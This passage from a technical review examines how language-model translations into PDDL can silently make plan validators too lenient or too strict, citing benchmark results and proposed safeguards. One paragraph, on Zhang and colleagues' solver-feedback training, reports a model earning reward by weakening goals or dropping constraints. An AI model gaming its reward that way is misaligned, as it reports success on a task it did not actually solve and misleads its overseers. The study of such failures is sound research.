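if *s* ⊆ *t* and *d* ⊆ del(*a*), then (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*) ⊆ (*t* \ *d*) ∪ add(*a*)

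The validator's state therefore contains every fact that should be true, and possibly some that should not be. Every sound plan still passes, but some faulty ones may pass too. Losing a precondition or a goal fact has the same result, because the plan then has fewer conditions to satisfy.

Losing an add effect or an initial fact works the other way. The validator's states then contain too little, so it may reject a sound plan, but it never accepts a faulty one. The same reasoning applies to the shorter plans that remain after deleting steps, which gives the effects on redundancy:

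| What the translation leaves out | Validity check | Redundancy check |
|---|---|---|
| A precondition, delete effect or goal fact | May accept a faulty plan, never rejects a sound one | May flag needed steps, never makes a removable set look necessary |
| An add effect or initial fact | May reject a sound plan, never accepts a faulty one | May miss redundant steps, never flags needed ones |

Adding an incorrect element to the translation has the opposite effect of omitting a necessary one. For example, an invented goal fact makes the check stricter, and an invented initial fact makes it more lenient.

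People usually notice translation errors that make the check too strict, because a rejected plan gives them a reason to look. But these errors can also hide a redundant step. In the tea example, if the initial state omits that the water is already hot, the boiling step looks necessary and the validator passes the plan without flagging it.

Translation errors that make the check too lenient don't cause it to reject sound plans, but causal-support analysis can help reveal them. If the analysis deletes a needed step and the rest of the plan still passes, the formal task is wrongly accepting a broken plan. For example, if `unload` has lost its precondition, the six-step plan without its loading step still passes, so the analysis flags step 3. A reviewer who knows that a parcel must be loaded before it can be unloaded will suspect the domain model.

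This only works if the written plan contains the needed step. With the same faulty `unload`, the validator accepts the missing-load plan, and the analysis reports only the detour because there is no loading step to flag. Likewise, if the user asked for the truck to return but both the plan and the formal goal omit this, neither check reports the omission.

Such double omissions may happen more often than chance would predict. If the same language model writes both the plan and the domain model, a single misunderstanding can lead it to leave the loading step out of the plan and the matching precondition out of the domain model. Separate authors would make this less likely, unless the request itself is unclear.

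The same reasoning applies against deleting flagged steps automatically. Suppose the translation drops the precondition of `unload`, but the written plan is sound. A tool that deletes every flagged step removes the loading step along with the detour. VAL accepts the shortened plan under the faulty model, but the driver arrives at B with an empty truck.

### Translation errors when checking written plans

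The study by Ramani and colleagues comes closest to measuring both kinds of error, hidden faulty steps and invented ones. GPT-5's verdicts were less accurate when it translated plans for a model checker than when it judged them directly. With translation, its accuracy was about 96%, or about 89% if unusable translations are counted as wrong.

The published precision and recall make it possible to work out which way the errors went. The last two columns leave out unusable translations.

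| Model and method | Unusable | Sound plans rejected | Faulty plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, formal translation | 6.9% | 6.7% | about 0.7% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 0.4% | about 0.5% |
| GPT-4o, formal translation | 34.6% | 54.5% | about 40% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 32.0% | about 3% |

GPT-5's translation errors mostly introduced faults that weren't in the original plans, so the checker rejected about one sound plan in fifteen. GPT-4o's errors also hid many real faults. With a weak translator, an exact checker can therefore perform much worse than the same model judging the plans directly.

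These rates don't capture every bad translation. A formal model can pass without fully reflecting the plan, as some of GPT-5's did, and if the plan happens to be valid, the case counts as a correct verdict.

The encoding that Ramani and colleagues use is also lenient in one way, because it only requires the goal to hold *eventually*, while PDDL tests the goal after the last step. If the delivery plan ended with an extra drive from A to C, the truck would finish in the wrong place, but both goal facts would have been true one step earlier. The plan would satisfy the encoding's goal condition, but VAL would reject it.

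### Problem files that work but describe another task

Most evidence on silent errors comes from a different use of translation, in which a language model writes the problem file and a planner then searches for a plan. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave language models a domain model and an English description of a problem, then compared the resulting problem files with references. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct.

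Differences in notation caused part of this gap. Two of the three domains had no object types, but the models kept adding them, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored types. Their best result, 34.2%, came from a model they trained on the task. Dantas and colleagues cite the same range, 24.8% to 34.2%, to support their claim that specification is the bottleneck, but newer models do far better.

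In October 2026, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues tested newer models on 300 of these problems in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58.0%, Gemma 4 31B 61.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 79.7%. The highest possible score was 80.7%, because 58 of the English descriptions contradicted their references. Sonnet 4.6 therefore missed only three of the other 242 problems.

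Nearly all the planning translations that were still wrong ran without an error. Vaccarino and colleagues tried repairing only the files that failed to run, and accuracy on the planning problems did not change.

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues compare how often files pass a full set of tools with how often they agree with a reference. A file is accepted only if it parses, conforms to the domain model, has a plan that VAL confirms, and passes a language-model critic's check for faithfulness to the description. The generating model gets up to three attempts. The table shows the results with one solved example in the prompt.

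| Model and problems | Accepted | Agrees with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, Planetarium | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5, Planetarium | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Planetarium | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, problems with time or numbers | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5, problems with time or numbers | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, problems with time or numbers | 100% | 21.7% |

For the problems in the lower three rows, Rosa and colleagues had no test of equivalent meaning and could only check whether the two files had the same structure after renaming objects. This check counts harmless differences in notation as mismatches, so those rows don't measure how many translations were wrong. On Planetarium without an example, 81.4% of GPT-5.5's files had the same structure as the reference, while 93.2% had the same meaning.

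That last run gives a usable estimate of how often the tools accept a problem file that describes the wrong task. They accepted all 59 of GPT-5.5's files, but four described a different task. Claude Opus 4.7 had no such cases. However, the task descriptions were mostly close to PDDL in form, and everyday requests leave out much more.

The checks also rejected good files. When GPT-4.1 mini worked on depot, logistics and satellite problems without an example, 18.3% of the final files matched the reference but failed at least one check. Attempts to repair the files lowered the share that matched from 66.7% to 56.7%.

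These studies don't directly give error rates for plan checking, because a planner adapts to a faulty file. If the file omits the road from A to B, the planner sends the truck through C and no one notices the error, but a validator using the same file rejects a written plan that drives directly to B. If the goal omits the truck's return, the planner leaves the truck at B, but causal-support analysis can flag the return in a written plan that includes it. Checking an independently written plan therefore tests the translation as well as the plan.

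Training on a planner's success can also encourage lenient translations. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, trained a small language model to write PDDL files, using a planner's results as the only outside feedback. They point out that such a model can earn reward by weakening the goal or removing a constraint. Their system solved 70.8% of problems on average but only 66.3% faithfully, so about 6.4% of the apparent successes solved a different task.

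### Domain errors that successful runs don't expose

A domain model can produce many working plans and still contain errors. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) notes that a correct plan doesn't show that the model is right, because a different task may happen to have the same solution.

Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this in practice in *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*. Their system, PDDLego+, explores a simulated environment and writes both PDDL files as it goes, revising them whenever planning or execution fails. In one environment, an agent searches for a coin in rooms connected by doors. Of the ten domain models they inspected from successful runs there, only three were complete. Five lacked the agent's starting room in the action for opening a door, and two lacked a condition about closed doors in the action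 for moving.

Gong and colleagues reused these domain models for new searches, which succeeded in 20 of 30 runs with complete models and 28 of 70 runs with incomplete ones. The incomplete models were good enough for many tasks, so a successful run did not show that a model was complete.

In household tasks, one typical error was a put-down action that did not require the agent to be holding the object. The faulty `unload` in the delivery example has the same error. If a sound written plan has the agent pick up a mug and put it on a table, causal-support analysis would flag the pick-up.

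TESS, the household planner by Xu and colleagues described earlier, had similar gaps. Its generated action rules let an agent with both hands full operate other objects, a dishwasher open while running, and an appliance switch on without being plugged in. Correct goals raised the success rate from 80.0% to 82.0%. Correct action rules raised it further, to 92.5%, so faulty rules lowered the success rate more than faulty goals did.

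Xu and colleagues also examined the 40 goals that their system mistranslated, 4% of the total. Some contained a harmless extra condition, such as standing near the dishwasher. In others, the model had turned an intermediate step into part of the goal. For an instruction to grab two objects and make sure both end up inside a container, the model's goal also required the agent to be holding them at the end. No plan can satisfy that goal, so a checker would reject every sound plan.

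### Safeguards and what they cost

Planetarium tests whether two problem files are equivalent by turning each into a graph of objects and facts. It adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever that goal is reached, then checks whether renaming objects makes the two graphs identical. The test would distinguish the short goal from the full one, because a truck that has delivered the parcel need not be back at A. Each comparison takes about 12 milliseconds.

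The reference file is the part of Planetarium's test that takes the most work to produce. Anyone who has a correct file for a new task no longer needs the translation, so the test is mainly useful for choosing a translator in advance. The step that completes the goals also needs separate code for each domain, and Zuo and colleagues wrote it for three. Laule and colleagues add that Planetarium assumes a fixed domain model. The Text2World benchmark does test generated domain models, but it doesn't check whether plans can run on them.

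Comparing domain models by exchanging plans takes less work. If a plan made with the generated model fails in the correct one, the generated model has rules that are too lenient. If a plan made with the correct model fails in the generated one, the generated model has rules that are too strict. *SPAR* (2025), a system that generates domain models for aerial robots, validates in both directions because solving a problem doesn't show that the domain model is right. This method still requires a correct model, and it tests only the plans exchanged.

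A user without a reference could have the request translated several times independently and investigate any disagreement, but this misses errors that repeat across translations. Vaccarino and colleagues generated three translations per problem with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. On the planning problems, a single translation was right 68.9% of the time on average, and always choosing the best of the three would have raised this only to 71.9%. On one set of 500 logic problems, Sonnet 4.6's three answers differed in only seven.

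Translating with different models should help somewhat, but it can't fix a misleading request. In the 58 faulty Planetarium descriptions, templates had swapped the tiles in every statement about which tile was above or to the right of another. All four models failed all 58 problems. The outputs the researchers inspected reproduced the mirrored grid, so agreement between translations would have wrongly suggested that they were correct.

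Rosa and colleagues suggest explaining the generated PDDL to the user in prose, though they haven't tested this. For the short goal, the explanation could be "The parcel must end up at B. The truck may end up anywhere." The second sentence matters most because it states what the goal leaves open, and people are more likely to notice a wrong statement than a missing one.

Fixed templates are safer than a language model for translating the PDDL back into English, because a model might mention the truck's return even when the PDDL omits it, simply because a return would be expected. But templates can also be wrong. The ones that produced the Planetarium descriptions from PDDL reversed the tiles and replaced every robot's position with the robot's own name. These errors survived because the benchmark generated and scored its problems automatically. The safeguard works only if a user reads the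 text.

**Plans that must fail.** The section on translation described how negative plans reveal a domain model that is too lenient. These four would expose the silent errors in the delivery table:

| Plan that must fail | Error exposed if it passes |
|---|---|
| Drive A to B, unload at B, drive B to A | Unloading doesn't require the parcel to be in the truck |
| Load at A, drive A to B, unload at B | The goal lacks the truck's return, or driving leaves the truck at A |
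| Drive A to B, load at A, unload at B | Driving leaves the truck at A |
| Load at A, load at A, drive A to B, unload at B, drive B to A | Loading leaves the parcel at A |

The third plan distinguishes between the two possible causes in the second row. Causal-support analysis would try the first two plans anyway, because they are the six-step plan with steps deleted. It can't produce the third, which changes the order of steps, or the fourth, which repeats one. The last error is also the one that didn't show up in the earlier table.

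Running such tests takes almost no effort, but someone has to make sure that each plan is faulty. Deleting a random step may not make it so, since the plan still works without the trip to C. If the language model that wrote the domain model also writes the tests, it may omit the same rule from both.

A human reviewer can check the domain model by asking, for each action, what must be true before it, what becomes true after it, and what stops being true. The last question is easy to forget because people rarely mention that a truck leaves the place it drives away from. The delivery domain has three actions and takes minutes to review, but larger models need a reviewer who understands both PDDL and the task.

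Reviewing a domain model is easier to justify when the model is reused. Balyo and colleagues describe video game testing, where experts develop one domain model and change it only after a major change to the game. The same model can serve hundreds of tests, and software reads the initial state directly from the game, so only the goal needs translating for each test. For a one-off request, reviewing the domain model may take longer than reading the plan.

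Language-model review is cheaper but has been unreliable so far. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts by their GPT-4.1 mini critic and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the critic had accepted three unfaithful files, including one that omitted an instruction to minimise recharging, and rejected eight faithful ones. When Vaccarino and colleagues had models review and rewrite their own planning translations, the models broke 254 correct files and fixed 159 incorrect ones.

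Their alternative, DRAGO, uses fixed rules to find errors, for instance by comparing the number of objects in the description with the number in the file. It keeps a rewrite only if it reduces the number of serious findings, and never lets a rewrite shorten the goal. On the same planning problems, it fixed 104 files and broke 12. But Vaccarino and colleagues acknowledge that these rules cannot detect a goal condition that was missing from the start.

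### Whether causal-support analysis reduces false acceptance

No published study appears to have measured false acceptance with and without causal-support analysis. The case for using this analysis to find translation errors therefore depends on the reasoning from definitions above, and nobody knows how often the plan and the translation omit the same thing.

An experiment would need plans from language models, separate translations of the tasks, and correct domain models to establish which plans are sound. VAL would check every plan under the generated translation, and the researchers would count the faulty plans it accepted. They would then add the analysis and count how many of those acceptances came with a flag that led a reviewer to the error.

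They would also have to count flags on steps that really are redundant, since these take up the reviewer's time without revealing a translation error. PlanBench already supplies tasks with correct PDDL files and a way to collect plans, so the main additions would be generated translations and reviewers.
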